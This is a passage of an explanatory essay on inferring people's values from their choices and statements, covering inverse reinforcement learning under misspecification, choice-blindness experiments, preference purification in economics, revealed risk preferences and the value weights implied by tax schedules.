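*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that findings from psychology can make assumed planners more accurate but will never remove every error. A nearly correct planner would be enough if it always led to nearly correct values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines mathematically whether it does.

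They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are exactly opposite. They then asked how far the inferred reward could be from the true one when the observer's assumptions were slightly wrong.

If Maria's choices are twice as noisy as the observer thinks, he will conclude that her preferences are half as strong as they are, but he will still get their order right.

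Errors about the discount factor are much more serious. For all the standard models, any error in the assumed discount factor rules out a guarantee better than a distance of 0.5. Maria's dinners show why. Suppose she finds them exhausting, so that *d* is −8,900, but she values a month of warm friendship at 10,000. With her true discount factor of 0.9, going to dinner is worth −8,900 + 9,000 = 100 pounds, and she will skip it for any offer above that. An observer knows that *w* is 10,000 and sees that her limit is 100 pounds, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. He calculates that *d* is 100 − 9,100 = −9,000. If an assistant then uses his figures with her real discount factor, it will value dinner at nothing and cancel it for a pound. If *d* and *w* were both about ten times as large and her limit were the same, the assistant would conclude that Maria should pay up to 900 pounds to avoid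 going.

The error is large because two big quantities nearly cancel, so a small change in the weight of one swamps the difference between them. If *d* were 10 and *w* were 100, the same mistake would change the value of dinner by only one pound. Skalse and Abate's theorem is about the worst case, and how much it matters depends on how often people's values nearly cancel in this way. Choosing dinner companions probably isn't such a case, but studying medicine may well be, since it involves years of hard work for rewards that come much later. Estimates of how people discount the future also vary a good deal, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely.

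They found the same problem with errors about what actions lead to. Suppose Maria sometimes drops in on a friend who is at home half the time. Finding the friend in is worth 10,000 to her and finding the house empty is worth −10,000, so on average the trip is worth nothing. An observer who knows these values but thinks the friend is home 51% of the time will value the trip at 200.

Another of their results is that in every model where a small change in rewards makes only a small change in behaviour, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. This is less alarming than it sounds. If Maria picks one film 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, a few unusual evenings could lead an observer to rank them the wrong way round. But she hardly cares which she sees, so the mistake would do her almost no harm. It counts as a large error because their scale measures only the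 order of preferences, not how strong they are.

Skalse and Abate accept that a less demanding scale might allow weaker guarantees. They also suggest considering only some reward functions from the start. This restriction would help if it excluded those with large quantities that cancel out, but the true reward function would have to be among those that remain, and we can't determine from behaviour whether it is.

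### What works, and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning has still had practical successes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters that reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better by the developers' measure of quality.

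The method assumes that travellers choose routes that serve their own preferences well, apart from some noise. If thousands of drivers take a slow road out of habit, the method will infer that they like something about that road. The model also looks only ten steps ahead. Kim and colleagues report that this predicts routes at least as well as looking ahead indefinitely. These assumptions do little harm in route recommendation, because the roads stay the same and people usually want the kind of route that others like them have chosen. Many reward functions would produce equally good recommendations, so nobody has to identify the true one.

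Economists have their own method of inferring values from choices, called *dynamic discrete choice*, and Rawat and Rust show that its mathematics is closely related to that of the machine-learning method. In both, people who seem to be maximising some reward make choices that look partly random. Economists attribute the randomness to things the person can see and the observer can't, whereas the usual machine-learning model gives the agent a direct preference for varying its actions. So the two fields can use the same formula but explain differently why Maria sometimes breaks a promise.

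Economists mostly want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate by much, so past data can't show what a large cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated different taxes. They concluded that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could make most people better off, bring in more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Their conclusion depends on car owners wanting the same things under the new taxes as under the old ones, and on the model having separated what they want from how they plan.

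*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) relaxes the assumption that the person already acts nearly optimally. It considers somebody who is still finding out what they like, such as a new subscriber to a film service. If we assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, we can do well by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite, but no method can reliably recover the rest of her preferences. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never watch another comedy, whether she quite likes comedies or can't stand them.

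If we instead make the stronger assumption that her choices gradually come to follow the softmax rule, with a known amount of noise, we can infer how much she likes each kind of film from how often she picks it. In both versions, we also assume, as Plott did, that she had fixed preferences to discover. If she is partly forming her taste as she watches, there is no fixed reward function to recover.

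Good choices can look like mistakes when the observer's records are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but nobody recorded it, an observer using a standard method may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time. The researchers instead calculate the smallest amount of missing information that would make the doctors' choices nearly optimal. They can't recover the information itself, and they assume the doctors are experts. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could conclude from the same data that a quarter of the treatments were mistaken.

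*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards without requiring anyone to be an expert, but it does require a limit on how far each person might fall short of the best. Suppose Anne always chooses route A, which we know is at most 0.1 worse than the best route, and Bob always chooses route B, which is at most 0.2 worse. Then B is at most 0.1 better than A and at most 0.2 worse. Each new person can narrow the range of possible rewards and never widens it. If the people vary enough, the method can find rewards that rank the best policy first, even if none of them comes close to following it. But somebody has to supply the limits of 0.1 and 0.2, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without already knowing a good deal about what the routes are worth.

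The method also always allows a reward function that gives every action the same score, because every choice is then optimal. Kim and colleagues have to add further requirements to avoid selecting it. Under that reward function, every participant is like the indifferent Maria, and recruiting more people would never rule it out.

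## Which to trust when words and actions disagree

When watching people isn't enough to settle what they value, we can ask them. Armstrong and Mindermann count the answers as more behaviour, which can be interpreted in different ways like any other behaviour, but most of us treat a person's own account of his values as a special kind of evidence. When that account conflicts with how he behaves, it is hard to know which to trust.

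Owen says that his children matter more to him than anything else. Last year he worked an overtime shift at a warehouse on 41 of the 52 Saturdays, and Saturday is the only day when he and the children are both free. We could trust what he does, because it is easy to say that his children matter most, and he gave up a day with them for each shift. We could instead trust what he says, because he said it calmly, while the shifts may reflect habit, pressure or poor judgement. A third option is to tell him that he worked 41 Saturdays and go by what he says then.

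Owen's words and actions may not conflict. When he says "My children matter most", he is talking about everything they mean to him, while each shift trades one Saturday for, say, 120 pounds. He could give up his job for his children without hesitation and still think that one more Saturday with them is worth less than 120 pounds towards the rent. He may even be working for their sake. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that an estimate of someone's values can be wrong because the observer misinterpreted their behaviour or started from a list that left out a value they hold. Owen's words and actions conflict only if the values he describes would have kept him at home more often.

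### Reasons for choices people never made

The best-known evidence against trusting people's stated reasons comes from experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one has been given something other than what one chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive. According to NEJM Clinician, 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed them what appeared to be the picture they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. Three of those times, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the rejected face.

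Participants missed 308 of 354 switches (87%), according to *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014). When the experimenters described such a trick and asked participants whether they would have noticed it, most were confident that they would. Some justified their choice by citing features found only in the face they had not chosen. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* adds that 70% of the switches were still undetected by the end of the experiment.

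Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, which are closer to values than a preference between two strangers' faces. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest current controversies. A lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had completely agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now seemed to have completely agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had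 reversed.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed controversies, counting the ones they mentioned only afterwards. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their opinion was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

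These results show that people can explain choices they never made as fluently as choices they did make, so a fluent and apparently sincere reason is poor evidence of what produced a choice. They don't show that people's reasons are usually false. A shopper who doesn't notice that someone swapped her tin of tomatoes at the till may still be right when she says she chose her tin because it was cheap.

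Later experiments have repeated the basic finding, at varying rates. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people accepted 77% of switched faces, although they could click a button to say they preferred the other face. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes to their own ratings.

But people may notice a switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer, which showed each of them the wrong photograph eight times. They reported 56% of the switches as they happened. After learning about the trick, they identified most of the others, bringing the total to 92%. On average, each person wrongly picked out fewer than one unswitched photograph, so they weren't guessing. Their pupils also widened more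 at the switched photographs, even when they didn't mention the switch. Ten people had reported nothing during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had gone along with it and given reasons for choosing the wrong photographs. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people report more switches when the experimenter seems less reliable. Some of what looks like blindness is therefore probably politeness or deference.

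This explanation works less well for the moral survey. Hall and colleagues also asked participants increasingly pointed questions afterwards and finally showed them the trick. Participants then said they had noticed only another 11% of the reversed principles and 1% of the reversed controversies. By that point, anyone who had kept quiet out of politeness had little reason to continue. The switched photographs were also easier to catch, because participants saw each one for five seconds and there were eight switches in a single session. The 87% for faces may well be too high for choice blindness in general, but many people in the park do seem to have defended a view they had rejected minutes earlier.

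Perhaps by then it had become their view. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people come to like the rejected option more after being told that they chose it, and Vogel and colleagues cite a case in which the change lasted at least a week. In Vogel and colleagues' own experiment, an ordinary switch had no clear effect on which face people picked later, but when the computer had dragged their cursor to the wrong face, the odds of their choosing their original favourite again fell by a factor of about 3.6.

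If people do adopt the reasons they give, a stated reason could be a bad record of why someone made a choice but a fairly good guide to what they will choose next. That would fit the view that deliberation partly creates our values. It would also mean that an interviewer who asks Owen why he works on Saturdays might change how he feels about it.

### Acts that mislead

What people do can be just as misleading. As we have seen, whether many employees save for retirement depends on what happens if they never fill in a form. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a study in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, than those who chose just after lunch. Both groups would be equally hungry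 when the snack arrived, so the difference came from how hungry they were when they chose.

Addiction is harder for someone who trusts only acts, because an addict's acts conflict with each other. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel model drug users as switching between a "cold" mode, in which they plan ahead, and a "hot" mode, in which they respond automatically to cues. Suppose one of Owen's colleagues has given up smoking and walks an extra ten minutes to avoid the shop where he used to buy cigarettes. Then someone lights up beside him at a bus stop, and he asks for one. Both the detour and the request are acts, so we need other evidence, such as what he says about smoking, to conclude that one shows what he values and the other is a lapse.

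In other cases the observer is wrong about what the options were, like Maria's friend, who knew about the overtime pay but not about the threat of being fired. If Owen's manager gives weekday work only to people who also accept Saturdays, his 41 shifts show that he prefers having a job to being unemployed, not that he prefers 120 pounds to a day with his children.

### Looking for preferences without the mistakes

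Many economists want to keep relying on choices but remove the errors from them, an approach Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. The aim is to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control, and to treat that as what they truly prefer.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made in conditions that impair people's ability to take in information, think it through or act on their decisions, and then relying on the preferences that are consistent across the remaining choices. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker prefer to correct the choices. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers to estimate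 how far the patient distorts probabilities and how much more heavily he weighs losses than gains. If the patient gives losses twice the weight of equal gains, for instance, the doctor changes the model to weigh them equally, removes the distortion of probabilities, and calculates which treatment the patient would choose with those corrections.

This assumes that counting losses double is a mistake and not something the patient cares about. Infante and colleagues use an experiment on coffee mugs to show how hard such an assumption is to support. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But even if the two figures are inconsistent, we don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

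Infante and colleagues argue that purification presupposes an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this agent thinks. Psychologists have found that people's mental processes often produce inconsistent choices, and consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much. Some economists identify the agent with the slow, reflective system that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking probably evolved later, to support the automatic kind, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

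They also imagine removing the errors completely. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information there is. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. Joe's choices would then depend on the display even with every mistake removed, and there would be no true preference for the cafeteria to satisfy. SuperReasoner is in much the same position as Hana with her two careers.

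One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification on the basis of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. On this account, we can call a set of preferences purified without claiming that anything in the person's head produced it. That answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle how much a mug is worth to a student, who could become consistent by valuing it at $3.12, $7.12 or anywhere in between.

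*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that economists' methods use different principles to infer welfare from behaviour. Some require that what is good for a person not depend on the context of the choice, while others defer to the consumer's own judgement. Joe's case shows why it is hard to satisfy both principles, since his judgement changes with how the counter is arranged.

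Purification works best when evidence other than the person's choices shows what the mistake was. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay a higher tariff for identical electricity have made a mistake, because the bills show which tariff costs less. If Owen takes Saturday shifts because he wrongly thinks they pay double, his payslip shows the error, and we can ask what he would do at the true rate. Purification works less well for a price of 120 pounds for a Saturday, because no document could show that the price was wrong.

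### Combining choices with reasons

Another approach is to collect choices and reasons together. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of 1,376 residents divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them wrote a reason for at least one choice. Annotators labelled the values in the reasons, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

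To infer values from points alone, the method started with a table of which values were relevant to each policy. A value counted as relevant if at least 20 of the reasons for that policy mentioned it. A value's score for a resident was the total points the resident gave to the policies it was relevant to. When a resident's written reasons disagreed with the resulting ranking, the method gave priority to the reasons and changed the table for that resident.

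For example, suppose Femke gives 70 points to generating energy at a few large sites and 30 to leaving things to the market. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to both policies and scores 100, while nature is relevant only to the large sites and scores 70. But Femke's only written reason is that she wants to keep wind turbines out of most of the countryside. Under the method, this means cost had nothing to do with her support for the large sites, so cost-effectiveness drops to 30 and nature, still at 70, ranks first.

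This rests on Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If Femke's values guided her choice, they should appear in her explanation of it. The choice-blindness experiments cast doubt on whether her values did guide her choice, though Femke was at least explaining points she had really given.

To test the method, two people familiar with the consultation read residents' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. Both gave a verdict on 269 comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 (45%). On those 122, the full method, which also used the reasons to break ties and resolve conflicts between policies, matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as points alone did, but only slightly more often than reasons alone.

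This is weaker support for combining the two sources than it seems. The judges had read the reasons, so any method that used the reasons had an advantage. The method based on points was also at a disadvantage because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it came top or joint top for every resident, however they divided their points. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right. The test shows that written reasons help a computer match human readers' rankings, but those readers often disagree with each other.

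The researchers also want the system to go back to the people whose points and reasons differ most. A language model would label the values in their reasons, and the system would ask them whether the labels were correct. Liscio and colleagues simulated this step using the annotators' labels, without contacting anyone. Choosing whom to ask by the size of the mismatch worked no better than choosing at random.

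The way the mismatch is measured may be part of the problem. The measure adds 2 for each pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and 1 for each pair that only one of them ties. With five values, the maximum is 20, and the average resident scored 8. If a resident's reasons mention none of the five values, all ten pairs are tied in that ranking, so she scores 10 if her points produce a ranking without ties. She would be ahead of the average resident in the queue for questions, although nothing she wrote conflicts with what she chose. The simulated system did tend to select people who had written less than average.

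Asking Femke whether the computer has interpreted her correctly is also different from asking which she stands by, her points or her reasons. The researchers eventually want to let people change their choices after reflecting on a mismatch, but they have not tested this.

### How much weight to give each

Statements and acts are both weak evidence of a person's values when people with other values would say or do the same. Nearly every parent says that their children matter most. If 95% of devoted fathers and 85% of other fathers would say so, Owen's saying it raises an observer's confidence in his devotion from 50% to only 53%. Asking his manager for fewer Saturdays is also a statement, but he might lose shifts he needs by making it. If 40% of devoted fathers and 10% of other fathers would ask, his request raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 80%.

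Acts deserve more weight when the person understood the options, could have chosen otherwise without serious hardship, and acted the same way in different circumstances. If Owen was free to refuse the shifts, knew what they paid, and also missed school plays on evenings when he had nothing else to do, hearing him say again how much he loves his children shouldn't change our minds. Statements deserve more weight when the act came from a default or a craving, or when the alternatives were very bad. They also help when an act could serve several values. For example, we can't tell from the shifts alone whether Owen wants money for himself, a school trip for his daughter or a day away from home.

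The most useful statements are specific ones that people make before they choose. "If they offered me Tuesdays at the same rate, I'd take them" is a prediction that Owen's manager could test. Choice blindness is also less of a worry here, because Owen isn't explaining a choice that somebody has told him he made.

If good evidence from words and actions still conflicts, it makes sense to show the person the conflict. Bleichrodt and his colleagues recommend interviews in which clients reconsider their inconsistent answers. The statistician Leonard Savage reconsidered his own inconsistent answers to a pair of problems devised by Maurice Allais. At first, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated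 his own theory of rational choice.

Savage rewrote all four options as lotteries with 100 tickets. He saw that in each problem, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he took, and that the other 11 offered the same choice in both problems. Anyone who accepts that the 89 tickets are irrelevant has to change one of the two preferences, but the theory doesn't determine which. They have to decide that themselves, and may be forming a preference as they do it.

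The same could happen to Owen when he sees the number 41. He might be shocked, ask for fewer shifts and keep to it, which would be good evidence that his statement was right and the shifts were a lapse. Or he might say that the children need a bigger flat and that he would do the same again. People sometimes defend an opinion because they see it written down as their own, so it would be better to ask him again a month later, in different words, and see what he does in the meantime. If he wants fewer shifts whenever the interviewer starts with his children and more whenever the interviewer starts with the rent, he probably has no settled ranking of Saturdays and shifts, and we shouldn't attribute one to him.

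## Reading a society's values from its policies and choices

Engineers and economists have tried to infer a society's values from the long record of what its members have paid for and tolerated, much as revealed preference theorists infer preferences from what Maria buys. They rely on this record because nobody can ask a whole society which of two inconsistent answers it stands by, as an interviewer could ask Owen. The record includes taxes, safety rules, and data on driving, flying and the deaths that result.

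### How safe is safe enough?

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used American accident and economic statistics to estimate how much danger the public would accept from technology in return for its benefits. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars a year per person. He tentatively concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards they can't avoid, such as food preservatives. He also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that brings twice the benefit can be roughly eight times as dangerous. He suggested that the death rate from disease serves as people's yardstick for other risks.

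These conclusions are about values only if people have accepted the risks they live with. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between risks and benefits. Without that assumption, a high death rate on the roads might only show that nobody has made them safer yet.

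The geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked the assumption in *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (The Washington Post, 1970). Starr had counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and compared nuclear plants with that figure. Lederberg replied that he could make electricity safer for his own family by paying for good wiring and looking after his appliances. He couldn't buy similar protection from a reactor accident, and he wasn't sure where he could emigrate to escape one. So even if people had reached an acceptable balance over household electricity, it wouldn't follow that they would accept the same number of deaths from a reactor.

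Starr (1970) replied in a letter that he had not advocated any standard of acceptable risk and had only tried to describe the balance American society had struck in practice. He called the analysis approximate and exploratory, and added that Lederberg's point supported his own distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks. His reply is fair, but he also wanted to learn which values were implicit in the balance, and he could do that only if people had had some say in it.

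Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tested whether Starr's data supported his formulas. The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, which were higher where mining was more dangerous. But miners would earn something even in a safe mine, so only part of their wage can be payment for danger. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another, 1.73 times as dangerous, pays $3.00. The second wage is 1.2 times the first, and 1.2 cubed is 1.73, so danger appears to rise with the cube of the wage. But if $2.00 of each wage is for the work itself, the payment for danger doubles from $0.50 to $1.00 while the danger rises by a factor of 1.73, which is much closer to a linear relationship. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 from the real wages, the relationship became roughly linear.

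For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit instead of the cube. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four data points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. The other three fitted a sixth power. If both curves were right, the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks could not be fixed. A thousandfold gap would close once the benefit had grown about fivefold.

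Moving a single point could greatly change Otway and Cohen's curves, so they didn't propose them as replacements. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries and got no more than about $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

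The pattern behind Starr's yardstick has another possible explanation. He noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, until its risk was close to that of disease. But Americans' real disposable income rose about fourfold while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, so people may have started driving because they could afford cars. Accident records also contain actual death rates, while people decide, as Maria did, based on what they believe the risks are.

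Doubts like these led Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues to ask people directly. In their 1978 survey, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how risky each of 30 activities and technologies was, how much it benefited society and what level of risk would be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine features, such as whether people took them voluntarily.

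The participants thought most of the current risks were unacceptably high, and they saw little relationship between an activity's risks and its benefits. However, the levels of risk they called acceptable were higher for more beneficial activities. The survey therefore supported Starr's idea that people will tolerate more risk for more benefit, but not his assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance between the two.

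The survey has the usual weakness of stated values, and 76 League members can't represent the United States. But Slovic and colleagues report that later surveys have consistently found that people consider most current risks too high. Those surveys also show that people care about more than whether a risk is voluntary. They mind a risk more if it is unfamiliar, uncontrollable, unfairly distributed or capable of killing many people at once.

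Counting deaths would miss most of the effects of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected it to cause few if any later deaths, but it did great damage to the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people took the accident as information about what might happen next.

### The values in a tax schedule

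Tax rates are a more promising guide to a society's values than accident statistics, because legislators choose them deliberately and voters argue about them. The standard theory of taxation starts with a view about how much an extra dollar matters to people at different incomes, then calculates the best tax rates. *Inverse-optimum* analysis assumes that the existing rates are the best ones and works backwards to the weight they imply for an extra dollar to each income group.

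Suppose a country has equal numbers of low earners and high earners. Each high earner makes $200,000 and pays 40% tax on everything above $100,000. The government considers raising that rate to 41% and giving the proceeds to the low earners. If nobody changed their behaviour, it would collect another $1,000 from each high earner.

But high earners would now keep 59 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, so they might work a little less. Economists measure this response with the *elasticity of taxable income*, the percentage by which taxable income rises when the share people keep goes up by 1%. Here the share falls by about 1.7%, so with an elasticity of 0.25, each high earner's income falls by about 0.42%, or $833. The government loses 40% of that, or $333, and has $667 left to give away.

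Each high earner is about $1,000 worse off. The lost earnings hardly add to this, because the high earner also gets some free time in return. If the 40% rate was already the best one, such a small change should make things neither better nor worse, so the gain and the loss must balance. With *g* for the weight on a dollar to each group:

1,000 × *g*(high) = 667 × *g*(low).

A dollar to a high earner therefore counts 0.67 times as much as a dollar to a low earner. This figure depends heavily on the elasticity.

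| Elasticity | What the government gains for each $1,000 high earners lose | Weight on a high earner's dollar if a low earner's counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | $667 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | $333 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | $0 | 0 |
| 1 | −$333 | −0.33 |

The 40% rate fits every row. Legislators who thought high earners would barely respond to tax must have cared about them almost as much as about low earners, while legislators who expected a large response must have cared about them much less. In the last row, the government would give up revenue to make high earners poorer. Legislators who set such a rate seem more likely to have misjudged the elasticity than to have wanted that result.

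In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) estimated the weights from all American income tax returns for 2012. They fall from about 1.15 for the lowest earners to about 0.65 for the highest, so under the tax system a dollar to the lowest earners counts as much as about $1.77 to the highest.

Hendren uses these weights as prices, not as a statement of what Americans value. Giving a low earner an extra dollar through tax credits costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to claim more. Cutting a high earner's taxes by a dollar costs about 65 cents, because high earners respond by earning more and paying tax on it.

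Suppose a new bus route would be worth $100 to low earners but would cost high earners $150. If we only added up the dollars, we would reject it. But the government could build the route and take the $100 back from low earners by trimming their tax credits, which would save the government $115. That would pay for tax cuts worth about $177 to high earners. Low earners would be no worse off, and high earners would be about $27 better off. We can accept this argument without believing that a poor person's dollar matters more. The argument requires good estimates of how people respond to taxes, but it doesn't require the tax schedule to reflect anyone's values.

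Hendren applies the same prices to economic growth. American households gained an average of about $18,000 between 1979 and 2012, but richer households gained most. He estimates that if the government had used taxes to spread the gains equally, each household would have gained about $15,000, because some of the money would have been lost in redistribution.

In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016) asked whether the weights can tell us what a society values. They calculated them for American income taxes from 1979 to 2010, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. With the average person's weight set at 1, the weight on the top 1% of earners was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Economists usually assume a far lower weight. One common assumption is that a dollar matters in inverse proportion to what a person already has. Under that assumption, an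 extra dollar to the average household in the top 1% in 2007 would have counted for only 3.9% as much as a dollar to the median family.

The weights also changed abruptly. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate on earned income from 50% to 28%, and the weight on high earners was much higher in 1990 than in 1980. Americans may have become far more concerned about the rich in those years, or their values may have stayed the same and the earlier law reflected them poorly. Estimates based on the weights therefore depend on the year chosen. Using weights from 2010, Lockwood and Weinzierl calculate that Americans would have given up 4.3% of the growth since 1979 for everyone's income to have risen at the same rate. With weights from 1980, the figure is about three times as high.

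These three claims can't all be true: that tax policy reflects the public's values, that the public is roughly right about how people respond to taxes, and that the public gives very little weight to an extra dollar for the rich. If the first and third are true, the tax rates make sense only if people believe the elasticity is at least about 1. The best estimates range from 0.12 to 0.40, and Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that the public believes it is that much higher.

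Either policy doesn't reflect the public's values, in which case the method has no moral authority, or it does, and economists have been assuming the wrong values. Surveys seem to favour the first possibility. In Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014, a substantial majority always said that upper-income people paid too little tax. In another long-running survey, only about 35% of Americans thought the political process reflected the interests of average citizens.

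Lockwood and Weinzierl then put Gallup's question to 200 people online, after showing some of them official figures. The share who said that upper-income households paid too little fell sharply among those who had seen how much federal income tax each fifth of the population paid. Each group had only about 50 people, so this is weak evidence about Americans in general, but it suggests that the Gallup answers depended partly on what people believed the rich already paid. Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right.

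### Whose values?

Lockwood and Weinzierl point out that if one congressional committee sets the tax rates, the weights are that committee's. But the rates may instead be a compromise. Suppose one party thinks a high earner's dollar should count for 0.2, the other thinks it should count for 1, and they agree on a rate that implies 0.6. An economist could calculate 0.6 correctly, but neither party holds that view. The rate may also depend on issues other than taxes, since one party might have accepted a lower rate in exchange for a new airport.

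The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a more extreme compromise, in which a legislature divided over abortion would forbid it to women born in even years and allow it to women born in odd years. Each side would get about half of what it wanted, but nobody holds a principle that would justify treating the two groups differently.

Policies also persist when nobody is choosing them. Suppose a town set a fine of 50 pounds for dumping rubbish in 1990 and never changed it. Inflation has reduced its real value every year, so an observer might conclude that the townspeople care less and less about litter, although no councillor has thought about the fine for decades. The townspeople are like the employees who stayed with their company's default retirement plan. Where some people have much more influence than others, a policy may be a good record of what the powerful want. People who live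 beside a chemical works may have had no say in where it went, and if they can't afford to move, staying doesn't show that they accept the risk.

Even if everyone had equal influence and voted on every question, the results might be inconsistent. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. They agree that, under the law, he owes damages only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

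| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder do what a contract would forbid? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's answers to the three questions contradict the law that all the judges accept. This is the *discursive dilemma*. The court can avoid it by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the third, in which case the builder pays, or by voting only on the result, in which case he doesn't. It isn't obvious which procedure reveals what the court really thinks. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No voting procedure can guarantee consistent answers to a set of connected questions if it must allow any consistent views the voters might hold, count all voters equally,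 and decide every question by the same rule, using only the voters' answers to that question.

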